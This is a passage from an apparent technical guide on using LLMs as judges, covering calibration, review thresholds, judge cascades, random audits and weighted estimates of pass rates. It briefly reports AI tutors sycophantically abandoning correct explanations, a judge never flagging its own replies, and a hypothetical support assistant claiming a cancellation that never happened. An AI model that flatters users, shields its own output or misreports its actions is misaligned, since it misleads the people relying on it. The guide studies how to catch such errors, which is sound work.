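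| GPT-4-turbo, stated percentage | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| GPT-4-turbo, Simulated Annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |
| Mistral-7B, label probability | 0.374 | 0.457 | 0.306 | 0.613 |
| Mistral-7B, stated percentage | 0.414 | 0.490 | 0.335 | 0.578 |
| Mistral-7B, Simulated Annotators | 0.075 | 0.632 | 0.103 | 0.654 |

The first two measures were badly overconfident. Simulated Annotators cut GPT-4-turbo's calibration error by more than half. When Jung and colleagues replaced the human decisions in its examples with random ones, the error was still only 0.113 on AlpacaEval and 0.079 on TL;DR. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than imitating particular people's decisions, perhaps from averaging over several prompts.

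Stated percentages have become much more useful since then. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, GPT-6 stated a probability with each verdict, and these probabilities separated its correct verdicts from its errors with an AUROC of 0.89 on RewardBench and 0.91 on JudgeBench. Both figures are far above the 0.55 that Jung and colleagues measured for GPT-4-turbo, though on different datasets. Small models may still be unable to state useful percentages. On MT-Bench, Badshah and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.50 for Qwen2.5-7B's stated percentages and 0.66 for its label probabilities.

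The wording of the prompt also affects calibration. Hsiao had ten GPT, Claude and Gemini models decide whether 2,700 texts were faithful to their sources and state their confidence in each verdict. Hsiao then added a warning that the judge had been overconfident in past evaluations and an instruction to argue for both verdicts before choosing. Calibration error fell for all ten models, for example from 12.7% to 9.1% for GPT-5.4, and the warning alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The longer prompt lowered the accuracy of the five older models by 1.8 points on average but raised that of the five newer ones by 0.7, so a team should retest its prompt when it changes models.

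Hsiao also compared stated confidence with scores computed from token probabilities, using four GPT models on summaries that experts had rated. Stated confidence matched the experts' ratings better with each new model, while the results for token probabilities went up and down. The comparison covers only GPT models because the other companies no longer provide token probabilities or never did.

There is less evidence about agreement over repeated runs. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested it on 50 hard science questions that GPT-4.1 mini had answered. Agreement had the highest correlation with correctness, at 0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for a probability-based measure, but stated confidence gave the best trade-off between the number of answers accepted and the errors among them. No measure was dependable enough to use alone. With only 50 questions, either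 ranking could be due to chance, and the model was answering questions rather than judging answers.

### Setting the threshold by cost

Suppose the support company loses $20 on average from a wrong verdict and pays $2 for a human review, and its reviewers are wrong on 4% of items. Let q be the judge's confidence and h the reviewers' error rate. Letting the verdict stand has an expected cost of (1 − q) × $20. Sending it to a reviewer costs $2 plus h × $20, because the reviewer may also be wrong. The company should therefore send it to a reviewer when

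(1 − q − h) × cost of a wrong verdict > cost of review.

Solving for q gives the threshold:

q < 1 − h − (cost of review / cost of a wrong verdict) = 1 − 0.04 − 0.10 = 0.86.

| Confidence | Expected cost if the verdict stands | Expected cost of human review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | $1.00 | $2.80 |
| 0.86 | $2.80 | $2.80 |
| 0.75 | $5.00 | $2.80 |

Chow's 1970 rule for character recognition has the same form, without the allowance for reviewers' mistakes. That allowance can be large. In *CulturalRiddles*, native speakers disagreed with each other on 27% of the answers that divided the judges. If both reviewers are equally reliable and make mistakes independently, each is wrong about 16% of the time (h = 0.16), and the threshold drops to 0.74. Less reliable reviewers should get fewer items, because their decisions improve less on the judge's. The company should measure h on low-confidence items,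 because reviewers may do much better on easy ones.

The rule also assumes that q is well calibrated. If verdicts with a stated confidence of 0.9 are right only 75% of the time, the company accepts them at an expected cost of $5.00 each when a review would cost $2.80. To check calibration, the company can have people label a sample of verdicts in each confidence range. It can then use the observed accuracy in place of q.

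Recalibrating with a formula is less dependable. *JEV-as-a-Judge* tried temperature scaling, which makes all of a judge's probabilities more or less extreme by an amount fitted to labelled items. By a standard measure, the error in the probabilities fell from 0.496 to 0.304 on HaluEval but rose from 0.449 to 0.475 on JudgeBench and from 0.192 to 0.216 on RewardBench. The fitting samples were small.

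### Setting the threshold by an error limit

Teams often can't put a price on a wrong verdict. They may find it easier to say that at most 10% of the verdicts they accept without review should be wrong. Jung and colleagues developed a test that finds a threshold meeting such a limit with a chosen level of assurance, here 90%. It works as follows:

1. People label a random sample of items, and the judge grades them with a confidence for each.
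2. Starting from a strict threshold, the developer counts the items at or above it and the judge's errors among them.
3. The developer calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the highest rate at which a sample of that size would still have at least a 10% chance of containing so few errors.
4. If the bound is within the limit, the developer tries the next lower threshold. At the first failure the search stops, and the last threshold that passed becomes the one in use.

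For the third step, let n be the number of accepted items, k the number of errors among them and δ the permitted chance of a misleading sample, here 0.1. The bound is the largest R for which

P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ.

Suppose the company labels a sample and gets these results:

| Threshold | Items accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Within 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 6.6% | Yes |
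| 0.90 | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 7.6% | Yes |
| 0.80 | 300 | 27 | 9.0% | 11.5% | No |

The company sets the threshold at 0.90. At 0.80, the observed error rate is below the 10% limit, with 27 errors in 300, but a judge with a true error rate of 11% could easily produce that result by luck. The 0.80 threshold would have been acceptable with no more than 22 errors. Even with no errors, the company needs at least 22 accepted items to show that the rate is below 10%, so the first threshold must not be so strict that fewer items are accepted.

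The guarantee depends on testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure, which keeps the total risk of accepting a bad threshold at 10%. If the developer instead tested many thresholds and picked any that passed, each test would be another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck.

The same test can set thresholds for a series of judges. Jung and colleagues started with Mistral-7B, passed items below its confidence threshold to GPT-3.5, and passed items below GPT-3.5's threshold to GPT-4-turbo. They set each judge's threshold using only the labelled items that earlier judges had passed on, and they divided the 10% risk equally among the three judges. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence was also below its threshold, the system abstained.

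On TL;DR they aimed for at least 90% agreement with people, using 500 labelled items to set the thresholds. They repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. In the table, coverage is the share of items that received a verdict, and the success rate is the share of splits in which the accepted verdicts reached the target:

| Method | Coverage | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% |
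| GPT-4-turbo, threshold of 0.9 taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, lowest threshold with observed error below 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three judges, thresholds set by the test | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Choosing a threshold by its observed error rate missed the target in about half of the splits. The test nearly doubled the success rate and lowered coverage by only two points, although using three judges may account for some of that. On Chatbot Arena conversations, with a target of 85%, coverage was 63.2% and the success rate was 91.0%. Using one simulated annotator there instead of five lowered coverage only to 60.9%, at less than a quarter of the cost.

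Badshah and colleagues object that exact bounds like these reject too many usable verdicts. Their method accepts a threshold if the number of errors, minus the error limit times the number of accepted items, is −1 or less. The company's threshold of 0.80 would pass, because 27 errors in 300 accepted items gives 27 − 0.1 × 300 = −3. This guarantee is weaker, because it keeps the error rate within the limit only on average over many labelled samples, and a team with just one sample may end up above it. In their experiments with a 10% limit, the average error rate was 9.7% to 9.9%, which leaves little margin for variation between samples. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) keeps the exact bound and recovers some coverage by giving uncertain items a second kind of automated evaluation before abstaining.

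### What the guarantee leaves out

The test assumes that the labelled items are a random sample of the items the judge will later grade, so a threshold set on a golden dataset full of disputed cases has no guarantee on ordinary traffic. Jung and colleagues tested one departure from this assumption by setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The success rate remained above 90% at every target from 70% to 90% agreement. They did not change the users' requests or the grading rules, and a threshold can become unreliable when either changes.

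The 10% limit is also an average over all accepted verdicts. The support company's judge could be wrong on 2% of delivery questions and 30% of warranty questions and still meet it. A team that wants a limit for each type of question needs to test each type separately, with enough labelled items for each. A verdict counts as wrong if it differs from the human label, or from the majority label if several people labelled the item, so any mistakes in those labels also affect the guarantee.

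Someone would still have to read the items on which the judges abstain, which were 44.3% of the total on TL;DR. These items also tend to be harder for people. Jung and colleagues had three to five people label each of 600 Chatbot Arena items. On average, 90% of an item's labelers agreed with the majority where the judges gave a verdict, compared with 82% where the judges abstained. If reviewers were wrong on 16% of the abstained TL;DR items and the error rate of the accepted verdicts was exactly at the 10% limit, the error rate over the whole dataset would be 0.557 × 10% + 0.443 × 16%, or 12.7%.

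### Escalation from JEV to GPT-6

A confidence threshold can only catch mistakes that a judge makes with low confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* measured the share of each judge's errors that came with a confidence of 0.9 or higher, and which a threshold of 0.9 would therefore miss:

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-6 | 41% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 68% |

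JEV makes far more errors than GPT-6 on JudgeBench, but a larger share of JEV's errors fall below the confidence threshold. JEV also costs less than 1% as much as GPT-6, which makes it a good candidate for a first stage.

The study's cascade runs JEV on each pair of answers in both orders and averages the probabilities. If the confidence is at least 0.9, JEV's verdict stands. Otherwise GPT-6 judges the pair without seeing JEV's verdict, and its decision is final. Escalation here means passing the item to a stronger judge. No person reviews anything in the cascade. The researchers chose the threshold on 96 labelled pairs and froze it before looking at results for the 1,610 test pairs. They later ran a live test on 570 pairs from two new collections of questions with checkable answers, with new thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99:

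| Test pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| Both together (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41.4% |
| Live test (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74.2% | 75.5% |

On the 1,610 pairs, the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 1.7 points. It could beat the stronger judge because JEV was right on some pairs that GPT-6 got wrong, and JEV's confidence on those pairs was often high. These figures rely on the benchmarks' own labels, some of which are wrong. In the live test, JEV was much weaker, and the cascade matched GPT-6 only by sending it nearly three-quarters of the pairs.

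The choice of threshold was fragile when the researchers relied on a simple estimate. Their original rule took the lowest threshold at which the cascade lost no more than two points to the stronger judge on the 96 labelled pairs. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, the rule chose 0.7, and the cascade then lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench, which had supplied only 32 of the 96 pairs. In repeated simulations with GPT-6, this rule broke the two-point limit 40% to 50% of the time. The researchers' stricter rule, which they used in the live test, also allows for sampling error. If d̄ is the average difference in accuracy between the cascade and the stronger judge on n labelled items, and s is the standard deviation of that difference, the rule requires

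d̄ − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02.

With about 100 labelled pairs, the stricter rule broke the limit about 5% of the time. Setting separate thresholds for the two benchmarks reduced this to 0.6%.

JEV's confidence was less reliable as a sign that its verdict was right when the worse answer was written more elaborately. RM-Bench, a dataset that varies the style of answers while keeping their content the same, includes many such pairs. JEV's AUROC was 0.76 on them, against 0.84 on pairs with matching styles. When its confidence was between 0.90 and 0.95, JEV was wrong on 26 of 151 such pairs, or 17%, compared with 5% of style-matched pairs. At the support company's prices, accepting the verdicts on those 151 pairs would cost about $3.44 each, more than the $2.80 for a review, even though JEV's confidence in them was well above the threshold of 0.86. With a threshold of 0.99, JEV would have been wrong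 on only 5 of 354 accepted pairs, but 76% of the pairs would have gone to GPT-6.

No threshold helped on general answers without a reference to check them against. JEV's AUROC on these answers was 0.498, no better than chance, yet its average confidence was 0.91.

The threshold for passing an item to a stronger judge should usually differ from the threshold for passing it to a person. A GPT-6 verdict cost about 1.2 cents in this study. If a wrong verdict costs $20 and GPT-6 is wrong on 7% of items, as it was on JudgeBench, the cost rule gives a threshold of about 0.93. The threshold is below 1 almost entirely because of GPT-6's own errors, since its fee is so small. Human review is expensive enough to lower the threshold, and reviewers have limited time. At the live test's escalation rate, the support company would have to read 7,400 of its 10,000 weekly answers, but it has time for only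 1,000 readings. A team could add human review as a third stage after the stronger judge, which the study leaves for future work.

A related choice is when to use a judge's slower reasoning mode. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a method for deciding this within a fixed computing budget. They caution that a selection rule tuned on one kind of data can exceed the budget or choose badly on another.

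### Choosing items under a fixed review budget

If more verdicts fall below the cost threshold than the reviewers can read, the company has to choose which to review. When all errors cost the same and reviewers are equally reliable on every item, the best simple policy is to review the 1,000 answers whose verdicts have the lowest confidence. This can waste effort if many of those answers are alike. After reviewers have settled 50 nearly identical questions about opened headphones, the company will learn very little from the next one.

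Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, take this into account. Their system, AURA, audits a judge that compares two answers, and it estimates for each comparison the probability that people would agree with the judge. It starts from a small set of comparisons that people have checked and then repeats four steps:

1. A small neural network learns from the checked comparisons, and from those it is already fairly sure about, to predict whether the judge is right.
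2. AURA adjusts each prediction according to how well it fits the predictions for similar comparisons and how closely the comparison resembles ones that people have checked.
3. It passes evidence from trusted comparisons to similar uncertain ones, which raises or lowers their estimates.
4. It scores the unchecked comparisons and sends the highest-scoring ones to people, whose labels feed into the next round.

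The loop stops when the estimates settle or the review budget runs out. The score in the fourth step is a weighted sum of four quantities, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

- Uncertainty is 1 − |2q − 1|, where q is now the estimated probability that people agree with the judge. It is 1 when q is 0.5 and 0.2 when q is 0.9.
- Informativeness is p(1 − p)(‖z‖² + 1), where p is the network's own prediction and z is the list of numbers with which it represents the comparison. It is high where a new label could change the network most.
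- Distance is 1 minus the similarity to the most similar comparison that people have already checked.
- Inflow is the amount of supporting evidence that the comparison received from trusted ones in the third step.

If the score adds only uncertainty and distance, with equal weights and no rescaling, a comparison with q = 0.5 and a similarity of 0.95 to a checked one scores 1 + 0.05 = 1.05. Another with q = 0.6 and a similarity of 0.3 scores 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. Reviewers would read the second one first because it is less like the comparisons they have already checked, even though the judge is more likely to be right about it.

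AURA also reverses verdicts that are probably wrong according to its final estimates, including ones that nobody has read. On 2,949 comparisons of answers to coding questions, this raised GPT-5.4's agreement with people from 63.9% to 67.2%, using about 101 human labels. Four standard methods trained on 590 labels all made the verdicts worse. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, agreement rose from 53.7% to 77.7% using about 279 labels, although results from separate runs differed by up to 9.8 points.

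Choosing review items by score rather than at random contributed little to these gains. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the full system improved agreement by 3.33 points, compared with 2.80 when items were chosen at random. When Zhang and colleagues left the network's internal representation untrained, random selection gained more than the score did, 2.59 points against 1.17. The third step mattered far more, because without it AURA reversed over 2,000 verdicts and agreement fell to 53.4%, about ten points below the judge's original level. A team with a fixed review budget should therefore compare any scoring formula with random selection on its own data before relying on it.

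## Mistakes on which the judges agree, and how random audits find them

Reviewers who read only disputed or low-confidence verdicts never see the answers that the judges all get wrong with high confidence. In the support company's week, they miss 400 wrong verdicts among the 9,200 agreed ones. A team can estimate the number of these errors with a random audit, in which people review randomly chosen items, including those on which the judges agreed with high confidence.

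### Agreed passes in a tutoring study

In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) reviewed the disputes between two LLM judges and also audited their agreements. The study tested whether AI tutors abandon a correct explanation under pressure. A simulated student states a misconception, the tutor replies, and the student pushes back, for example by saying that the misconception is in their class notes. The judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, decide whether the tutor's second reply still corrects the mistake or gives in, which the study calls sycophancy. The same two models served as the tutors.

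The judges graded 4,529 usable replies and disagreed on 530. Kasneci and Kasneci read all 530 and marked 520 as sycophancy. They also read 100 randomly chosen replies on which the judges had agreed. Two of these were unusable, and they changed 10 of the other 98 from a pass to sycophancy.

The judges agreed on 4,529 − 530 = 3,999 replies. If 10 in 98 of those verdicts were wrong, there would be about 410 wrong verdicts. The exact 95% interval for the error rate is 5% to 18%, or roughly 200 to 720 replies. Disputed replies were an excellent place to look for sycophancy, but any rule that sent replies to a person only when the judges disagreed would probably have missed a large part of it.

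The reviewers were the study's authors, who had written the definition of sycophancy, and they settled the disputes by discussion. Their labels therefore don't show how often independent readers would agree. Many replies were borderline, because a tutor who reassures a student and concedes a small point may be teaching well or giving in. GPT-5.2 flagged 120 replies as sycophantic, while Claude flagged 634. Reviewers with a standard closer to GPT-5.2's would have overturned fewer of the passes on which the judges agreed, so the 10% depends partly on how strict the authors' standard was.

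GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 2,263 replies it had written as a tutor, so when both judges passed one of those replies, GPT-5.2's vote added no assurance to Claude's.

### Why judges make the same mistakes

The nine judges in Kohli's study were wrong on 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Using models from different companies doesn't remove the problem, since the two judges whose errors were most alike were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike.

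In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, LLM judges repeated 96% of JEV's most confident errors, and more expensive models from the same companies repeated them too. Some of these errors may reflect different standards rather than mistakes. On six of the seven datasets with graded scales, JEV and all the LLM judges gave lower scores on average than the human raters, who may have followed unwritten conventions.

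When a question has a correct answer, a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

A judge's error rate on one system may therefore not hold for another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about AI agents, whose judges read long records of actions. It recommends auditing a random sample in which each record's chance of being selected is known. If the support company replaces its assistant, it needs a new audit, even with the same judges.

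### What 300 readings can establish

Suppose the company improves its judges. In a later week they again agree on 9,200 answers, but only 2% of those verdicts are wrong. If reviewers read only the disputes, they miss these 184 errors. Reviewers can still read 1,000 answers a week, so the company gives them 700 of the 800 disputes and 300 of the agreed verdicts, both chosen at random. They find six errors among the 300 agreed verdicts.

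The best estimate is 6/300, or 2%. The exact 95% interval runs between two error rates, p_low and p_high, which satisfy

P(6 or more errors in 300 | p_low) = 0.025

P(6 or fewer errors in 300 | p_high) = 0.025.

The solutions are about 0.7% and 4.3%, so the 9,200 agreed verdicts contain between roughly 70 and 400 errors. The company can rule out a 10% error rate but can't tell whether its judges are excellent or mediocre. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many readings, or 1,200, which is more than the whole weekly budget. The company could instead pool the audits of several weeks if the judges and the assistant stay the same.

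When the judges' errors are this rare, reviewers' mistakes can distort the count. In *CulturalRiddles*, native speakers disagreed with each other on 3% of the answers on which the judges agreed, which suggests that each speaker was wrong about 1.5% of the time. At that rate, reviewers would wrongly overturn four or five of the 294 correct verdicts in the audit, nearly as many as the six real errors. A second person should therefore read every overturned verdict before the company counts it as an error.

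### Why failures in the review queue mislead

In the original week, 520 of the 800 disputed answers (65%) are bad, compared with 10% of all answers. This rate mostly reflects what makes the judges disagree, so it can change even when the assistant doesn't. For example, if the company revised judge B to stop failing good answers, fewer good answers would enter the queue and the percentage of bad answers there would rise.

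Medical researchers call the underlying problem verification bias. It arises when doctors check the diagnosis mainly in patients whose first test was positive, then estimate the test's accuracy using only the patients they checked. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same bias arises when people mostly check a model's low-confidence outputs, because errors among the confident ones are underrepresented.

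If the company replaces the disputed verdicts with its reviewers' labels and keeps the agreed verdicts, it would count 520 bad answers among the disputes and 100 that both judges failed, which gives a pass rate of 93.8%. The true rate is 90%. Most of the gap comes from the 390 bad answers that both judges passed.

Choi and colleagues also give a formula for the range of possible pass rates, given the human labels and no assumptions about the unread items. Reviewers found 280 of the disputed answers good. The 9,200 answers they didn't read could all be bad or all be good, so the pass rate lies between 2.8% and 94.8%. Narrowing that range requires either trusting the judges or checking a random sample of the verdicts on which they agree.

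### Correcting the judge's average

The average human label equals the average judge verdict plus the average difference between the two. Every item has a judge verdict, but the difference is known only for items that people have labeled. The company can estimate the average difference if it knows each item's inclusion probability, the chance that the item was chosen for human review.

Let Jᵢ be 1 if the judge passes item i and 0 if it fails it, and let Hᵢ be the human label in the same form. Let πᵢ be the inclusion probability, and let Rᵢ be 1 if a person reviews the item and 0 otherwise. Then, for N items,

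estimated pass rate = (1/N) Σ Jᵢ + (1/N) Σ Rᵢ(Hᵢ − Jᵢ)/πᵢ.

If people review an item one time in four, its difference counts four times when they do, which on average makes up for the three times in four when they don't. The average of Rᵢ/πᵢ is therefore 1, so the second sum averages out to the total difference over all items, and the judge's errors cancel. This holds however bad the judge is, although a bad judge makes the estimate less precise.

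In this small example, the judges disagree on two of ten answers. Reviewers read both of these and two of the other eight, chosen at random. The table gives judge A's verdict for the disputed answers.

| Item | Judge's verdict | Correct verdict | Inclusion probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (disputed) | Pass | Fail | 1 |
| 2 (disputed) | Pass | Pass | 1 |
| 3 | Pass | Fail | 0.25 |
| 4 to 9 | Pass | Pass | 0.25 each |
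| 10 | Fail | Fail | 0.25 |

The judge passes nine of the ten items, and the true pass rate is 70%. Item 1 always contributes a difference of −1. If the random draw includes item 3, that item contributes −1/0.25, or −4, and the estimate is (9 − 1 − 4)/10 = 40%. Otherwise, the estimate is (9 − 1)/10 = 80%. Seven of the 28 possible pairs include item 3, so the average estimate is (7 × 40% + 21 × 80%)/28 = 70%, which equals the true rate. With only two random readings, no single estimate is correct, but with hundreds, a single estimate comes close.

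If the reviewers read only the two disputed items, the other eight have an inclusion probability of zero, and the formula would have to divide by zero. The company can only leave those eight out, so its estimate is 80% every time. More weeks of data would make the company more confident in this wrong estimate without correcting it.

If an item's inclusion probability is only 1 in 1,000, an error found there counts 1,000 times and can swing the whole estimate. Teams can avoid this by giving every item a reasonable minimum chance of being read. They also need to set the probabilities before anyone starts reading. If a reviewer then swaps a dull item for a more interesting one, the recorded probabilities will be wrong.

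Weighting the audit results greatly changes the estimated sycophancy rate in the tutoring study. Kasneci and Kasneci report an overall rate of 14.1%, counting each of the 10 overturned passes once. But each usable reply in the audit represented about 41 agreed replies. The judges' totals imply about 112 agreed verdicts of sycophancy and 3,887 agreed passes. If 10 in 98 of those passes were wrong, about 397 more replies were sycophantic, and the total is 520 + 112 + 397, or about 1,030. That is a rate of 23%, with a range of about 18% to 29% because of uncertainty in the audit.

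Weighting can also lower an error rate. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, audited labels for CyberGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce known software vulnerabilities. A language model had checked twice whether each task's materials were consistent, and the two runs agreed on 1,400 tasks. Human reviewers then re-examined 90 of these without seeing the labels, with two people working independently on each task. They deliberately read a larger share of the tasks labelled inconsistent:

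| Agreed label | Tasks | Reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 1,134 | 40 | 0 |
| Fixed program may still contain the described flaw | 149 | 25 | 2 |
| Other inconsistencies | 117 | 25 | 0 |

The raw error rate is 2 in 90, or 2.2%. Both errors were among the 25 tasks sampled from a group of 149, out of 1,400 tasks in total, so the weighted rate is (149/1,400) × (2/25) = 0.85%, or about 12 wrong labels. This estimate is uncertain because the reviewers read only 40 tasks in the largest group and found no errors there. When a sample of n items contains no errors, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, which for this group is 7.5%, or 85 tasks.

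### How many human reviews are enough?

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses this correction to plan studies. An LLM judge first rates all N items, and then people rate a random subset of n items, chosen with probabilities the researcher has set. The final estimate combines both sets of ratings. Many teams instead use human labels only to check that a judge is good enough, then report the judge's ratings alone.

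To find n, the researcher first works out n*, the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision without a judge. The researcher also needs R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings can predict, which usually comes from a pilot study. If σ² is the variance of the human ratings and every item has the same inclusion probability π = n/N, the two designs are equally precise when

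σ²/n* = (1/N) [σ² + ((1 − π)/π) σ²(1 − R²)].

The first term in the brackets is the uncertainty that would remain if people rated all N items. The second is the penalty for relying on the judge's ratings for the rest. Solving for n gives

n = N n*(1 − R²) / (N − n*R²).

Suppose a study would need 200 human ratings without a judge, and R² is 0.7. It needs only 65 human ratings if it also has 2,000 judge ratings, and 93 if it has 400. However many judge ratings are added, the number of human ratings needed can't fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60.

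The support company's judges predict human labels less well. Judge A has an R² of about 0.04 and judge B about 0.41. To match the precision of 200 human labels alone, the company would need 193 labels with judge A or 120 with judge B, even though both judges have at least 90% raw agreement with people. These figures apply if the company first converts each verdict into the probability that the answer is good, which for judge A is 91% after a pass and 50% after a fail. If the company put A's raw verdicts into the formula instead, 200 reviews would give a slightly less precise estimate than those 200 human labels alone.

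If the pilot study overestimates R², the formula will call for too few human reviews. Kim's design also treats human ratings as correct, so reviewers' mistakes cause errors in the result.

An alternative is to correct the pass rate using the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, but this often saves no human labels. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge each other's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions. Even under idealised conditions, only six of 56 pairings needed fewer human labels with this method than with people checking a random sample of answers. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as the random sample.

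### Should uncertain items get more reviews?

Once a team knows its inclusion probabilities, it can review uncertain items more often without biasing the estimate. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) developed a method that raises the chance of review as the model's uncertainty rises. In theory, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from making each item's chance proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on similar items:

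π(x) ∝ √E[(H − J)² | x],

where x is what the team knows about the item before anyone reviews it.

Reviewing more items of the kind on which the judge is less reliable can usually save only a small share of the human ratings a study needs. Kim calculated that the saving over uniform sampling was at most 12.9% when R² was 0.8 for one kind of item and 0.1 for the other, and about 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3.

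Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers, which they grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 human labels, sampling each group in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.46 percentage points in the estimated accuracy. The best possible allocation, which requires knowing the answers in advance, lowered the error only to 2.41. Taking equal numbers from every group raised it to 4.56, because many labels went to small groups that had little effect on the total. A simple random sample that ignored confidence would have had an error of about 2.8 points.

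*Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026) tested the approach of *Active Statistical Inference* on data that arrive one item at a time. That approach mixes uncertainty-based and uniform sampling in equal parts, partly because a wrong uncertainty estimate can give an item a tiny chance of review and a very large weight if it is reviewed. On a post-election survey, uniform sampling alone gave slightly narrower confidence intervals than the mixture. On two other real datasets and one synthetic one, it was about as good as the mixture and often slightly better.

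They also proved that, among rules that adapt to past data but don't use the current item's features, the best in the long run gives every item the same chance of review, equal to the budget divided by the number of items. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, cites this as proof that uncertainty-driven sampling has no asymptotic advantage for estimating a mean, but the proof doesn't cover rules that use the current item's uncertainty. The evidence against those rules comes from the experiments on four datasets. A team whose confidence scores are unusually good at predicting the size of errors could still gain from such rules.

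### Finding errors and estimating their rate

The best way to use 1,000 readings depends on whether the company wants to find bad answers or estimate how many there are. The table compares three plans for the original week. It shows judge B's pass rate, corrected with the inclusion-probability formula, and gives the standard error of that rate in the last column.

| Plan | Disputed answers read | Agreed answers read | Bad answers found that a judge had passed | Standard error of the pass rate |
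|---|---|---|---|---|
| All disputes first | 800 | 200 | 528 | 1.3 points |
| In proportion to group size | 80 | 920 | 91 | 0.70 points |
| Most precise estimate | 160 | 840 | 140 | 0.67 points |

Reading all the disputes first finds almost six times as many bad answers as proportional sampling but nearly doubles the error in the pass rate. This is the best of the three plans if the company wants to repair bad answers or collect difficult test cases, and the 200 random readings are still enough to correct the pass rate to within about 2.6 points either way. If the company needs to detect a two-point change in quality from one week to the next, it should move most of its readings to the agreed answers. Fine-tuning the split would help little, because the most precise plan is only slightly better than proportional sampling.

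Adaptive sampling can help more when the goal is to find a problem in one place. Li simulated a decline in quality on a single topic, which a cheap judge couldn't detect. The system sent a sample of items to a stronger judge and sampled a topic more often as evidence of a decline there grew. This cost 21% to 28% as much as having the stronger judge grade everything, and less than a fixed sampling rate that detected declines more reliably. However, it was slower to raise the alarm, and on the faintest declines it was no better than a fixed rate with the same budget. The topics had to be monitored separately, because a monitor that pooled them never detected a mild decline, even when it sent 30% of items to the stronger judge.

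Adaptive allocation also works well when every item needs its own accurate score. The method in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) divides a fixed number of judge calls among items, giving more calls to items whose scores vary more from run to run. It estimated the judge's average score for each item with the same worst-case error as the closest practical alternatives, using almost half as many calls.

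## How reviewers settle an escalated case

An audit treats the human label as correct, so its results depend on how well reviewers choose that label. Disputed answers often need more than one reading because reviewers disagree about them too.

An adjudicator settles a conflict between earlier labels or verdicts by examining the evidence and the grading rule, then choosing a label and giving a reason. A second opinion adds one more independent label and may leave the conflict unresolved. A majority vote resolves the conflict by counting labels, without anyone asking why they differ. In an override, someone with more authority replaces an existing label they think is wrong, which can happen even if nobody had disagreed before.

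Majority votes work well when reviewers are usually right. If three reviewers are each right 84% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right 93% of the time. When reviewers are usually wrong, voting can lower accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from more than 420 members of the public. Across eight sets of questions, individuals were right 43.5% of the time and majorities 49.9%. But on SHADE-Arena, which involves spotting sabotage by AI agents, individuals were right 43.8% of the time and majorities 42.2%. An adjudicator can do better than a vote by bringing in evidence or expertise that the first reviewers lacked.

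### Five possible findings

Suppose a customer asks the support assistant to cancel an order that she placed that morning. The assistant replies that it has cancelled the order and that she will have her money back within five days. Judge A passes the reply, judge B fails it, and the first human reviewer passes it. The adjudicator then opens the order log and the company's policy. Depending on what she finds, the case can end in five ways:

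| Finding | What the adjudicator sees | Label | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge erred | The log shows the cancellation, and the policy promises refunds within five days. Judge B had assumed that the parcel had already shipped. | Pass | Developers give judge B the log or revise its instructions. |
| The human label was wrong | The log shows no cancellation. The first reviewer had taken the assistant's word for it. | Fail | The reviewer gets feedback, and someone checks that reviewer's similar labels. |
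| The rule is ambiguous | The assistant cancelled without asking the customer to confirm. The rule requires confirmation but doesn't say whether her request counts. | None yet | The rule's owner rewrites it, and reviewers relabel the items it affects. |
| Evidence is missing | The log for that morning is lost. | Cannot tell | Someone looks for another record. If none exists, the item stays out of the judges' error rates. |
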